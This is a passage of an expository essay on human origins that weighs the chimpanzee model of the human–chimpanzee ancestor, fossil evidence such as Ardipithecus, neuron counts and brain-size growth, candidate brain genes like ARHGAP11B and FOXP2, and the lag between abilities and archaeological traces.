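Two lines can also acquire the same trait independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. Duda and Zrzavý looked for the most parsimonious history of many traits together and inferred an ancestor that lived in gorilla-like groups, with one male and several females. If so, many of the social similarities between humans and chimpanzees evolved twice. Wilson reports that this amount of convergence is within the usual range for biological data.

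Knuckle-walking shows how convergence can mislead. Chimpanzees and gorillas walk on their knuckles, orangutans don't, and humans walk upright. If the ancestor of all the African apes and humans walked on its knuckles, there were two changes, because knuckle-walking evolved once and humans later switched to walking upright. If gorillas and chimpanzees evolved it separately, there were three. Morimoto, Nakatsukasa and colleagues (2018), in *Femoral ontogeny in humans and great apes*, accept that a knuckle-walking ancestor is the most parsimonious explanation. But they found that the thighbone changes shape differently from birth to adulthood in chimpanzees and gorillas, which suggests that the two had independent histories. This evidence is indirect, since two species could inherit the same way of walking and later come to grow differently. White, Lovejoy and colleagues (2015), in *Neither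 chimpanzee nor human, Ardipithecus reveals the surprising ancestry of both*, report that intensive searches have produced no convincing knuckle-walkers from the Miocene, which ended about 5.3 million years ago.

Researchers can at least check a theory about walking against bones. They have much less to check a theory about cooperation or imagination against.

### The dispute over chimpanzees as a model

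In *The Chimpanzee Has No Clothes* (2008), Sayers and Lovejoy observed that most attempts to reconstruct the behaviour of early hominins used the chimpanzee as a model. Researchers using such a model fill gaps in their knowledge of an extinct species with what they know about a living one. If male chimpanzees form alliances against their neighbours, for example, a researcher might assume that early hominins did too. In 2012, Sayers, Raghanti and Lovejoy extended the criticism, arguing that chimpanzees are specialised animals, so a model based on them gives the last common ancestor features that evolved only later, on the chimpanzee line. Moll quotes their conclusion that the ancestor was "scandalously unlike a chimpanzee or bonobo".

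Vaesen (2014), in *Chimpocentrism and reconstructions of human evolution*, identifies three ways researchers use chimpanzees: to decide which human traits are unique, to set the starting point for the evolution of those traits, and to test the resulting explanation. A mistake about chimpanzees can therefore carry through the whole argument without being checked against independent evidence. Vaesen proposes comparing many more species to address this.

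In *Chimpanzees and Human Evolution* (2017), Muller, Wrangham and Pilbeam argue that the last common ancestor was chimpanzee-like. They think it probably lived in African rainforest around eight million years ago, ate fruit and walked on its knuckles. They base their case on fossils, anatomy, growth and genetics, so the criticism that researchers merely assume a chimpanzee-like ancestor does not apply to them.

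Much of the case for the chimpanzee model depends on gorillas. Supporters think a gorilla is roughly an enlarged chimpanzee. If both species inherited the same body plan, the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably had it too, because it lived after the gorilla line had split off. Supporters also think the African apes stayed in their ancestors' forests and so had little reason to change. *Fossil apes and human evolution* (Almécija, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) disputes both points. It cites measurements showing that gorillas differ from chimpanzees in ways that size can't explain, and argues that the last common ancestor lived in woodland.

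Different traits support different models of the last common ancestor. Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, compared more than 120 muscles of the head, neck and forelimbs. They found only four minor changes on the chimpanzee side since the split from humans, and none in bonobos since they separated from chimpanzees about two million years ago. Bonobos are therefore the better model for these muscles. But MacLean (2016), in *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition*, cites studies of skull growth in which chimpanzees resemble gorillas and bonobos differ from both. Grabowski and Jungers (2017), in *Evidence of a chimpanzee-sized ancestor of humans*, support the chimpanzee model for body size, and Carvalho and McGrew, in *The origins of the Oldowan*, defend it for the evolution of technology.

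The choice of model matters most for theories about social behaviour. MacLean suggests that early humans had to become less aggressive and more tolerant before they could cooperate and learn from one another as we do, but his account assumes a chimpanzee-like ancestor. If the ancestor was already as tolerant as a bonobo, much of this change was unnecessary. The choice matters much less for theories about grammar or science, which neither chimpanzees nor bonobos have. It seems sensible to hold, as Wilson does, that both species probably differ from the ancestor in important ways, but that the ancestor was still more like them than like us in many of the ways that matter.

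### What fossils constrain

The most informative fossils close to the split belong to *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which lived in Ethiopia 4.4 million years ago. White and colleagues describe a partial female skeleton, known as Ardi, and remains of more than 100 other individuals. They infer that the species lived in woodland, climbed carefully and walked upright on the ground.

| Feature | Living chimpanzee | *Ardipithecus ramidus* | Living human |
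|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs | Long arms, short legs | Arms and legs about equal | Long legs |
| Palm | Long and stiff | Short and more flexible | Short and flexible |
| Big toe | Grasping | Grasping | In line with the other toes |
| Male canine teeth | Large and self-sharpening | Small and blunt | Small and blunt |
| Brain | Small | About as small | About three times as large |

Ardi's hand is not halfway between a chimpanzee's and a human's, and her limb proportions are closest to those of much older apes. White and colleagues conclude that the last common ancestor also lacked the chimpanzee's long arms, stiff back and adaptations for knuckle-walking. They quote the biologist T. H. Huxley, who wrote in 1860 that the common stock of two species "need in no respect be intermediate" between them.

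The conclusion is plausible, but Ardi was not the ancestor either. If Yoo and colleagues have the date of the split right, she lived 1.1 to 1.9 million years after it. Almécija and colleagues date the split to between 9.3 and 6.5 million years ago, which would put her 2.1 to 4.9 million years after it. By her time, the males of her species had already lost their large canines. The species could have lost some chimpanzee-like features too, though its resemblance to older apes makes this less likely.

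Researchers also disagree about whether *Ardipithecus* was a hominin. Smith and Wood (2017) warn in *The principles and practice of human evolution research* that convergence is common in primates, so a few human-like features may not be enough to place a fossil on the human line. White and colleagues reply that Ardi's species shares four independent groups of features with later hominins, in its canines, skull base, pelvis and feet. It's unlikely that all four evolved twice.

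Chimpanzees have almost no fossil record. Almécija and colleagues report that nobody has found a reasonably complete fossil clearly from the early chimpanzee or gorilla line. Tropical forests preserve bones badly, and most excavation has taken place in eastern and southern Africa. Pilbeam compared his colleagues to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Without a series of fossils, researchers can't say when chimpanzees acquired their present features or which features their ancestors lost.

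Almécija and colleagues combine evidence from living apes, early hominins and Miocene apes. They infer that the last common ancestor held its trunk upright and climbed well, but did not necessarily hang beneath branches or walk on its knuckles. They think chimpanzees have kept its brain size, body size and foot shape, while early hominins were closer to it in their hands and limb proportions. The details remain open, and Almécija says in the American Museum of Natural History's *Studying Fossil Apes Key to Human Evolution Research* that "there's no consensus whatsoever" among accounts of hominin origins.

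Although Almécija and colleagues reject a chimpanzee-like body, they think the ancestor had mental abilities like those of living great apes, and probably a complex social life and tool traditions. Parsimony supports this view for abilities that all great apes share. The starting point for the evolution of human intelligence is therefore more certain than that for human walking, at least in outline.

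### Ten steps or one leap

Even if we know the starting point, we still don't know how many steps followed it. Imagine that the human line went from an ability of 0 to 10 in ten equal steps, while the chimpanzee line stayed at 0. Some populations stopped changing at each stage, so for a time there were hominins at 1, 2, 3 and so on, but all of them died out except the population that reached 10. A psychologist testing the surviving species today would find one at 0 and another at 10, just as she would if the human line had gone from 0 to 10 in a single leap.

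We can't infer the number of steps between the last common ancestor and humans from the width of the gap between them. Fossils show that every hominin except *Homo sapiens* is extinct, and any population between the ancestor and us would have been a hominin, so the gap would be empty today whether we evolved in one leap or ten steps. Without the fossil evidence, an empty gap would weakly favor a leap. Suppose each of nine intermediate stages left a population with a 10% chance of lasting until today. The chance that all nine disappeared would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so an empty gap would be about 2.6 times as likely after a leap as after ten steps.

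The gap between apes and humans would probably have looked different 100,000 years ago, when Neanderthals and other hominins were also alive. If those hominins could have been tested on grammar, planning and copying, their scores might have filled the gap, or they might have clustered near those of apes or humans.

Parsimony doesn't solve this problem, because the number of changes depends on how the researcher divides up the traits. For the same species and family tree, the most parsimonious history contains one change if she lists language as a single trait that humans have and apes lack, but three if she separately lists the learning of new sounds, grammatical structure and the urge to share information, and apes lack all three. So a history with "one gain of language" isn't evidence that language arrived in one step.

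### What many species can add

Comparisons across many species are better for testing why an ability evolves. One hypothesis, for example, is that large social groups favoured self-control. Comparing only humans and chimpanzees can't test this, because they differ in too many other ways. But if the same selection pressure acted on many lineages, self-control and group size should rise together across species.

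MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species. Performance rose with absolute brain size, not with brain size relative to the body. Species that lived in larger groups did no better. In a separate experiment on lemurs, however, group size predicted skill at judging what another individual could see. Another team tested how readily 15 primate species acted for others' benefit, and the best predictor was how much care the young received from individuals other than their mothers. These results suggest that different parts of human intelligence may have had different causes, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that derives all of them from one change in social life.

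The results are still correlations. Large-brained species also tend to have large bodies and long lives, and closely related species are not independent tests because they may have inherited an ability from a common ancestor. Experiments on domesticated animals avoid some of these problems. MacLean describes foxes that became more responsive to human signals than a control line. He attributes the change to a calmer temperament and cites similar differences between domestic and wild ferrets. If he's right, a change in temperament can improve social skills without a new mental faculty.

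Other species may also have some of the human ingredients separately. Marmosets and their relatives raise their young cooperatively and may have the motive to help others but little ability to understand their minds. Great apes understand something of other minds but may lack the motive to help. MacLean thinks humans became unusual by combining the two. This fits better with the ingredients working only together than with either being enough by itself.

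Researchers can also test whether humans fit the trend found in other primates. They estimate how a trait varies across species with factors such as body size or diet, adjust for how closely the species are related, and predict the human value. If the prediction is close, humans may be an extreme case of a familiar pattern. If it's badly wrong, something unusual probably happened in the human lineage, though the test doesn't show how many changes caused the difference. MacLean describes human cognition as the product of "myriad incremental evolutionary changes", but the comparisons he reviews don't establish that.

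### One human lineage

Science and industry arose in only one lineage, so we have no second case for testing explanations of them. Smith and Wood think this rules out a scientific answer to many questions about why human traits evolved. They compare such questions to asking why the asteroid at the end of the age of dinosaurs hit what is now Mexico rather than Siberia. Geologists can show that the impact happened, but they don't try to explain its location.

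Hominins began to walk upright, lost their large canines, made stone tools, grew larger brains and learned to talk. All of these changes came before science, so all of them correlate with it perfectly, and we can't separate the causes with only one line. With a hundred independent lines of apes, we could check whether lines with large brains but no language ever built cities. Our one case is also not a random sample, since only an intelligent species could ask how intelligence evolved.

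Smith and Wood probably go too far if they mean that no causal claim about human origins can be tested. A single history can still count against an explanation if events happened in the wrong order or too far apart. Charles Darwin suggested that walking upright freed the hands for tools, which encouraged larger brains and culture, with each change reinforcing the others. Fossils show that upright walking and small canines came millions of years before the large increase in brain size. Upright walking may have been necessary for the later changes, but it didn't quickly cause them by itself.

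A unique event can have parts that also occurred elsewhere. No other animal has built a city, but many have evolved larger brains, cooperative care or the ability to learn sounds, and researchers can study the causes of each. Tattersall and colleagues think that even the growth of the hominin brain occurred separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. But these lineages had already inherited upright walking and much else from a common ancestor, so only the later part of their evolution was independent.

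## Differences in brains and genes

Any change in inherited ability on the human line must have left traces in our DNA, and probably in our brains. Researchers can measure both directly, which they can't do with the social life of an extinct ancestor. But they have found so many differences between humans and chimpanzees that it is hard to tell which ones matter.

### Counting neurons

By the usual counts, humans have about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees about 28 billion, which is about the same ratio as for brain volume.

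Neurons are too numerous to count one by one, and their density varies a great deal across the brain. In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided both problems by turning brains into a kind of soup. *All brains are made of this* explains that they break up preserved tissue in a salty detergent, which destroys cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei in a small, well-mixed sample gives an estimate of the number of cells in the whole brain. A stain that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, then distinguishes neurons from other cells. For example, if a litre of soup contained 170 million nuclei per millilitre and half took the stain, the brain would have had 85 billion neurons.

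The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four brains, all from men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated from the published averages that the four brains had about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. With so few brains, the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other count he found, of five elderly women, gave an average of 67 billion. Both teams used the same method, and nobody knows why their results differ so much. Among the women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion.

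The chimpanzee figure seems to be an estimate from brain size, not a count of neurons in whole brains. If it's right, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

Herculano-Houzel's main finding is a difference between rodents and primates that is much too large for counting errors to explain, though Goriely worries that researchers build rules about brain size on such uncertain numbers. In rodents, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so brain mass rises roughly with the number of neurons to the power of 1.5. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, and Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of 35 kilograms. In primates the power is close to 1, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) suggests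 that such differences could explain why a cow and a chimpanzee, both with brains of about 400 grams, behave so differently.

According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain weighs what a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh. Our cortex is large, at about 82% of the brain's mass, but it holds only 19% of the brain's neurons, which is within the range of 12% to 25% that *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives for most mammals.

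So the human brain looks like an enlarged version of an ordinary primate brain, as we would expect from Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory of rising capacity. But this isn't evidence against Merge, because the few extra connections in Berwick and Chomsky's imagined circuit would not noticeably change the brain's weight or number of neurons.

### Whether a large brain is enough

An older idea is that intelligence depends on brain size relative to body size. Human brains are about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our size and three times as large as expected for a primate. But the same measure ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, and Herculano-Houzel cites evidence that gorillas are more cognitively able.

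Absolute brain size doesn't explain human intelligence either, because an elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as ours. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls predicting that an African elephant might have as few as 3 billion neurons in its cortex. In 2014, she and her colleagues reported a count of 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. The whole brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but almost all of them were in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement.

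The hypothesis that neuron number made the difference is therefore more plausible if it refers to neurons in the cortex. Whales may be a problem for this version. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the usual human figure of 16 billion. They sampled thin slices instead of dissolving the tissue. Estimates depend on the method and sample, and three studies of human brains produced averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion.

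Even if the whale count is right, it shows only that having many cortical neurons isn't enough to produce science in some animals. It may still have been enough in our ape ancestors, who already had hands and lived on land. To find out, we should look at other hominins.

We can make a rough estimate of their neurons by assuming that a brain of 1,330 ml holds 86 billion and that the number rises in proportion to volume. An experiment on fish gives this assumption some support. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, studied guppies from lines that breeders had selected for large or small brains, and found that the number of neurons had changed along with size. The hominin estimates are:

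| Species | Brain volume | Estimated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml | 29 billion |
| *Homo floresiensis* | About 430 ml | 28 billion |
| *Homo naledi* | 465 to 610 ml | 30 to 39 billion |
| *Homo erectus*, Kenya | 825 ml | 53 billion |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 ml | 91 billion |
| *Homo sapiens*, ice age | 1,499 ml | 97 billion |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | 1,330 ml | 86 billion |

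Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do, by this estimate. They never farmed or built a city, but neither had *Homo sapiens* by the time Neanderthals died out around 40,000 years ago. Neanderthals would be evidence against brain size as a sufficient cause only if the two species behaved very differently while both were alive, which is a question for archaeologists.

The small-brained species raise the question of whether a large brain was necessary. Besides the toolmaker *Homo floresiensis*, they include *Homo naledi*, found in a cave near Johannesburg. Its brain was less than half the size of ours, and it lived at the same time as Neanderthals, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. In 2018 Ralph Holloway and colleagues studied the inner surface of *naledi* skulls and found that the frontal lobes were shaped more like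 a human's than an ape's. Both species may have inherited some reorganisation of the brain from earlier *Homo* and kept it in a small brain. If so, size alone can't explain what separated *Homo* from other apes. We don't know whether either species could talk, so they don't show that language is possible with 30 billion neurons.

### Whether the brain grew in jumps

Researchers disagree about whether hominin brains grew steadily or in bursts. Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, tested six statistical models against the volumes of skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old. A model of gradual increase fitted best by far.

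Du and colleagues then asked how average brain size had risen. The average can rise because brains grow within a lineage, because a large-brained species appears, or because a small-brained one dies out. If one species has a brain of 400 ml and another 800 ml, the average is 600 ml. When the first dies out, the average rises to 800 ml, although brains have not grown in either species. They attributed 88% of the total increase to growth within lineages when they divided the fossils into few species, and 64% when they divided them into more.

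In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 285 skulls. They repeated their analysis a thousand times, each time with different plausible dates, body weights and family trees. Brains grew relative to body size within species, and they grew faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. Püschel and colleagues think this contradicts the older view that brains stayed the same for long periods and then grew in brief bursts. They note that the acceleration would fit a feedback loop in which larger brains and richer culture each favoured the other.

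In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined 14 earlier studies and found a less smooth increase. Brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until about 700,000 years ago, and then rose again. Gingerich treated the fossils as one broad lineage, while Püschel and colleagues separated the species and allowed for body size, so the two analyses don't measure quite the same thing. The dates of his phases are also uncertain, and the last rise could have begun at any time between 1.1 million and 400,000 years ago.

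Nobody in this debate has found a sudden jump in brain size, so the dispute matters less than it might seem to the question of whether there was a decisive step. Even Gingerich's two periods of growth lasted about 500,000 and 700,000 years, or 20,000 and 28,000 generations.

The growth in brain size also doesn't need an unusual cause. Du and colleagues calculated how fast ordinary natural selection could enlarge a brain. Over t generations, average brain size is multiplied by (1 + βe)ᵗ, where β is the strength of selection and e measures how readily the trait responds. With a typical β of 0.28 for animal traits and an e of 0.00006 for human brain size, brains would grow by a factor of 1.2 in 300,000 years. At that rate, the brain of *Australopithecus afarensis* would reach the ice-age human average in about two million years. Brains within hominin lineages mostly grew more slowly, so selection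 for larger brains was probably intermittent.

Selection may not have favoured large brains directly. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the increase in hominin brain size as a by-product of selection on egg-bearing follicles in the ovary, which were genetically linked to brain size. The link appeared only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and something like cumulative culture. One model does not settle the matter, but it shows that a trait can grow greatly without selection favouring it directly.

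Researchers can typically date the fossils only to within about 100,000 years, so a jump that took 5,000 years could look gradual. The fossils also preserve the size and outer shape of the brain but not its circuits.

### Wiring and working memory

Growth changes how a brain is wired, even if its design stays the same. According to Herculano-Houzel, the number of neurons in a primate cortex that connect to distant regions grows as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.841. A cortex with three times as many neurons therefore has about 2.5 times as many with long connections, and their share falls by 16%. Connections become more local, and regions can specialise more. A researcher who found this difference between humans and chimpanzees might mistake an effect of brain size for a special human adaptation.

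People have made similar claims about the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which we need for planning and self-control. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats figures from the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who thought the region made up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports that Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons in human evolution. Part of the disagreement is about the region's borders. Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, explains that researchers can define it by its layers of cells, its connections or its function, and that each definition includes different tissue.

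Levy thinks that the very front of this region grew most, and that this growth gave humans a larger working memory, a better ability to link distant ideas, and more abstract thought. Patients with severe prefrontal damage show how much we depend on the region. Some will grasp an examiner's hands even after he tells them not to, and say they can't help it. But losing an ability when part of the brain is damaged doesn't show that the ability appeared when that part grew.

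The psychologist Frederick Coolidge and the archaeologist Thomas Wynn went further, proposing that a mutation completed the modern mind by improving working memory in *Homo sapiens*. This would be a decisive step, but the evidence for the brain change is weak. Most of the detailed experiments on prefrontal cells that Levy reviews used rhesus monkeys, whose ancestors separated from ours roughly 20 million years before the chimpanzee line did. A difference between monkeys and humans could have arisen at any point in those 20 million years, so other apes might share it.

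### How similar the genomes are

Humans and chimpanzees differ in about 1.2% of single DNA letters where their genomes line up. People often quote this figure for all of the two species' DNA, but it leaves out stretches that only one species has, or that each has in a different number of copies.

Older ape genomes had many gaps, mostly in these regions. Yoo and colleagues filled them in with complete sequences. The single-letter difference stayed at about 1.5%, but between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome turned out to have no one-to-one alignment with another species' genome. Humans and chimpanzees are near the bottom of that range, so by the broadest measure their genomes are closer to 85% alike than to 99%.

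The lower number doesn't make us less closely related to chimpanzees, and we can infer little about minds from it. Much of the DNA that doesn't line up consists of repeats near the middles and ends of chromosomes, where people also differ from one another. But some of it contains duplicated genes, including several of the best candidates for a role in human brain growth.

Even a 1.2% difference in about 3 billion letters is about 36 million changes, of which perhaps half happened in the human lineage. Most of them probably do nothing. Many researchers focus on DNA that doesn't code for proteins but controls when and where genes are active. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals How Evolving DNA Powers Human Brain Development* (2025) describes work on human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in our ancestors. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage*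 (Tan, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) links one fast-changing stretch to neural development and flexible thinking.

### Testing candidate genes

Biologists can test a candidate genetic difference by adding the human version to an animal or to chimpanzee cells, which shows what it can do there. They can also remove it from human cells, which shows whether normal development depends on it.

Mice are the easiest animals to use, but their brains are small and smooth. Ferrets have folded brains, and marmosets are primates. Researchers also grow organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue, from stem cells. Researchers can use them to compare humans directly with chimpanzees, whose embryonic brains are almost impossible to study. But organoids resemble very early brains and don't learn or behave.

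Most of the candidates affect progenitors, the cells that divide to produce neurons. Small changes in progenitors can have large results. If every progenitor divided once more before turning into neurons, the number of neurons would double, and fewer than two extra rounds on average would triple it. So a single genetic change could in principle have given an ape a human-sized brain. The main candidates are:

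| Gene | Change on the human line | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARHGAP11B* | Partial copy of an older gene, then a one-letter mutation | Copied about 5 million years ago | Doubled one group of progenitors in chimpanzee organoids |
| *NOTCH2NL* | Partial copies of an older gene that became active | 3 to 4 million years ago | Kept progenitors dividing for longer |
| *SRGAP2C* | Partial copy that blocks the original gene | About 2.4 million years ago | Gave mouse neurons more connections |
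| *TKTL1* | One altered building block in a protein | After the split from Neanderthals | More progenitors in mice and ferrets |
| *NOVA1* | One altered building block in a protein | After the split from Neanderthals | Altered calls in mice; disputed results in organoids |

The evidence is strongest for *ARHGAP11B*. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported in 2015 that the gene increased the number of progenitors in embryonic mice and made some of their normally smooth brains fold. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues reported that marmoset fetuses with the gene developed a larger and more folded neocortex. The team ended the pregnancies before birth because nobody could predict how such an animal would behave. In 2022 Jan Fischer and colleagues found that adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, which can divide several times, and that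 blocking it in human organoids reduced the number to the chimpanzee level.

This result is impressive, but it concerns one type of cell in very young tissue. Adult mice with the gene had a larger neocortex and more flexible memory, but nothing like human intelligence. The gene's date also fits poorly with the growth of the brain. If the copy appeared about 5 million years ago, brains stayed close to ape size for some 3 million years afterwards. The later mutation that gave the gene its present function may have occurred much nearer the start of brain growth, but nobody knows when.

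Two teams linked *NOTCH2NL* to brain growth in 2018. People who lack a stretch of chromosome 1 that contains the gene tend to have small heads, and people with an extra copy of it tend to have large ones. But the same region is also rich in a protein segment called DUF1220, and *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* argued that extra copies of this segment drove the growth of primate brains. People who lack the region lack both, so we can't tell from head size alone which one matters.

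*SRGAP2C* makes synapses, the contacts between neurons, mature more slowly and lets each neuron form more of them. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues showed that cortical neurons in mice with the gene received more input from other parts of the cortex, and that the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart. The gene arose about 2.4 million years ago, close to when the first *Homo* appeared.

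*TKTL1* and *NOVA1* are the candidate genes that could separate us from Neanderthals, and both are disputed. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version of *TKTL1* produces more progenitors than the Neanderthal one, and concluded that modern humans probably made more neurons in the frontal lobe. Roberto Herai, Katerina Semendeferi and Alysson Muotri replied that some living people carry the supposed Neanderthal version. If those people think and talk normally, the change can't be decisive, even if it does increase the number of progenitors.

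Muotri's own team had put the older version of *NOVA1* into human organoids and found that they developed differently. Critics, some of whom later worked on the *TKTL1* paper, argued that the editing had probably damaged one copy of the gene in some cells. Muotri's team rejected this. In 2025 Yoko Tajima and colleagues gave mice the modern human version, and the animals' calls changed. They also checked about 650,000 human genomes and found only six people without that version. Hearing those six people speak would be more informative than recording more mice, but the records were anonymous.

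### The history of *FOXP2*

*FOXP2* is an example of a promising candidate gene that failed. In the 1990s researchers studied the KE family in London, in which about half the members across three generations had severe trouble with speech and some trouble with grammar. In 2001 Cecilia Lai, Simon Fisher and colleagues traced the problem to a mutation in *FOXP2*, which newspapers soon called the language gene.

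The next results seemed to support the name. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard and colleagues found that the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's in two places, and estimated that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years. That date fit the view that language arose suddenly. When Enard and another team put the two changes into mice in 2009, the pups' calls changed and some of their neurons grew longer branches.

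Later studies contradicted these dates. In 2007 Johannes Krause and colleagues found both changes in Neanderthals, so the changes probably happened before the Neanderthal and modern human lines separated. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no sign that the gene had spread recently in a much more varied set of human genomes. The original result came from the particular mix of people in a small sample.

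The KE family's difficulties show that speech needs a working *FOXP2*, much as Planer and Pain's fire needs oxygen. They never showed that a new version of the gene gave us speech, because the family's mutation is neither of the two changes in *FOXP2* that separate humans from chimpanzees. It damages a gene that many animals have.

### A virus in the chimpanzee genome

In October 2026, ScienceAlert reported that an ancient virus might have stopped chimpanzees from developing brains like ours (Cockerill, 2026, *Tiny Genetic Tweak From An Ancient Virus*). The study behind the article is careful, but its result is narrower than that claim.

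*Retroviral insertions contributed to the divergence of human and chimpanzee brains* (Gerdes, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) examines a virus that left 158 copies of its DNA in the chimpanzee genome. Cells shut down viral DNA by attaching chemical tags to it, and the tags can spread to neighbouring genes. Forty-five genes had a copy of the viral DNA inside them, and ten of these were active at different levels in human and chimpanzee organoids. The clearest difference was in *LINC00662*, which was active in every human sample and silent in every chimpanzee sample. When the researchers cut the viral DNA out of chimpanzee stem cells, the gene switched on. *LINC00662* produces an RNA molecule that doesn't code for a protein, although ScienceAlert describes the gene as carrying instructions for one.

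Gerdes and colleagues silenced the gene in human organoids to find out what it does. The organoids grew to a normal size and contained the usual mix of cells. After 30 days, a stain for young neurons and their extensions was weaker than in untreated organoids. A second stain, for more mature branches, showed a similar decline that could have been due to chance. Genes involved in growing extensions became more active, which the researchers interpret as the cells compensating.

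Nobody tested whether switching the gene back on makes chimpanzee neurons grow differently. Gerdes acknowledged this in the same article, saying of the chimpanzee experiment, "It does not show that removing it would transform brain development."

The change also seems to have happened in chimpanzees rather than hominins. The virus arrived on the chimpanzee line after it separated from ours, and the gene works once the virus is gone, so the simplest reading is that the common ancestor had a working gene and chimpanzees lost it. If so, *LINC00662* may help explain why chimpanzees differ from us, but it can't be the change that set hominins on their path.

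### One genetic step or many

The candidates in the table appeared at different times over about 5 million years, and the list keeps growing. *A cis-acting structural variation at the ZNF558 locus* (Johansson, Brattås and colleagues, 2022) reports that *ZNF558* is active in human but not chimpanzee forebrain progenitors. A later paper from an overlapping group, *LINE-1 retrotransposons drive human neuronal transcriptome complexity and functional diversification*, reports that silencing *LINC01876*, a human-specific gene, makes organoids smaller. Some of these genes also depend on one another. For example, idw's *How did the large brain evolve?* (2025) describes a pair of human-specific genes in which one makes progenitors multiply and the other turns them into a different type of progenitor. Testing either gene alone would give a misleading idea of what it contributed.

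Studies of living people point to many small effects as well. Srinivasan, Bettella and colleagues (2018), in *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution*, looked at stretches of DNA that selection may have favoured since our line split from the Neanderthals'. Variants linked to education and test scores were two to three and a half times as concentrated there as expected. The result is shaky, because it only just passed the usual statistical test and variants linked to height were about as concentrated. It also concerns many variants with tiny effects rather than one powerful mutation.

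There is fairly strong evidence that the human brain did not triple in size through a single genetic step, although an extra round of cell division could have tripled it at once. Fossils show that the brain grew over two million years, and several genes that arose at different times affect the number of progenitor cells.

The case for a change in wiring is much weaker. None of these experiments tests grammar, joint attention or reasoning about hidden causes, because a mouse has none of these to improve and an organoid has no behaviour at all. A gene can add neurons without explaining why anyone would use them to build sentences. A supporter of Merge can therefore say that the right mutation is still undiscovered. This is possible, but the number of candidates is limited. When Kay Prüfer and colleagues compared a Neanderthal genome with those of living people in 2014, they found only about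 a hundred changes to proteins that all the living people shared and the Neanderthal lacked. Researchers could test every one of them. If the mutation is instead among the roughly 31,000 other single-letter changes on the same list, it will be harder to find it and to show that it was enough by itself.

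## The archaeological record and its dates

Genes and skulls may show when hominin brains changed, but they reveal little about how hominins used them. Archaeologists study the things hominins made, and can date many of them. If a decisive step gave our ancestors language or a better way of learning, new kinds of objects should appear later in the record, but nobody knows how much later.

### How far a trace can lag behind an ability

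A new ability appears in the archaeological record only if someone uses it to make something new, enough people copy the result for an example to survive, the material lasts, and an archaeologist digs in the right place and recognises it. The oldest known example of a behaviour therefore shows that the ability existed by that date, but not how much earlier it began.

Farming shows how long the delay between having an ability and using it can be. People began to farm independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within about the last 12,000 years. The ancestors of New Guineans had parted from those of Europeans and Chinese roughly 50,000 years ago. It's very unlikely that each population separately evolved a new mental ability just before it began to farm. Their common ancestors probably had the ability already, but nobody farmed for almost 40,000 years. A warmer,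 steadier climate after the ice age explains at least part of the timing. Industry is an even clearer case. It began in Britain about 250 years ago and reached every inhabited continent within about eight generations, far too quickly for a change in the brain to spread with it.

People may also use an ability only in ways that leave nothing behind. Stibbard-Hawkes examined the possessions of living African foragers and found that people with a full symbolic life may leave almost no lasting sign of it, because they move often and use materials that rot. Archaeologists who had only the remains of such a camp could easily underestimate its inhabitants' abilities.

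### The supposed revolution 50,000 years ago

Longrich's *When did humans evolve to become fully human?* describes a gap in the record that started a long debate. Fossils and DNA suggest that people who looked like us evolved around 300,000 years ago, but complex technology and art seem to begin 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. Longrich thinks modern brains evolved first and complex culture developed later.

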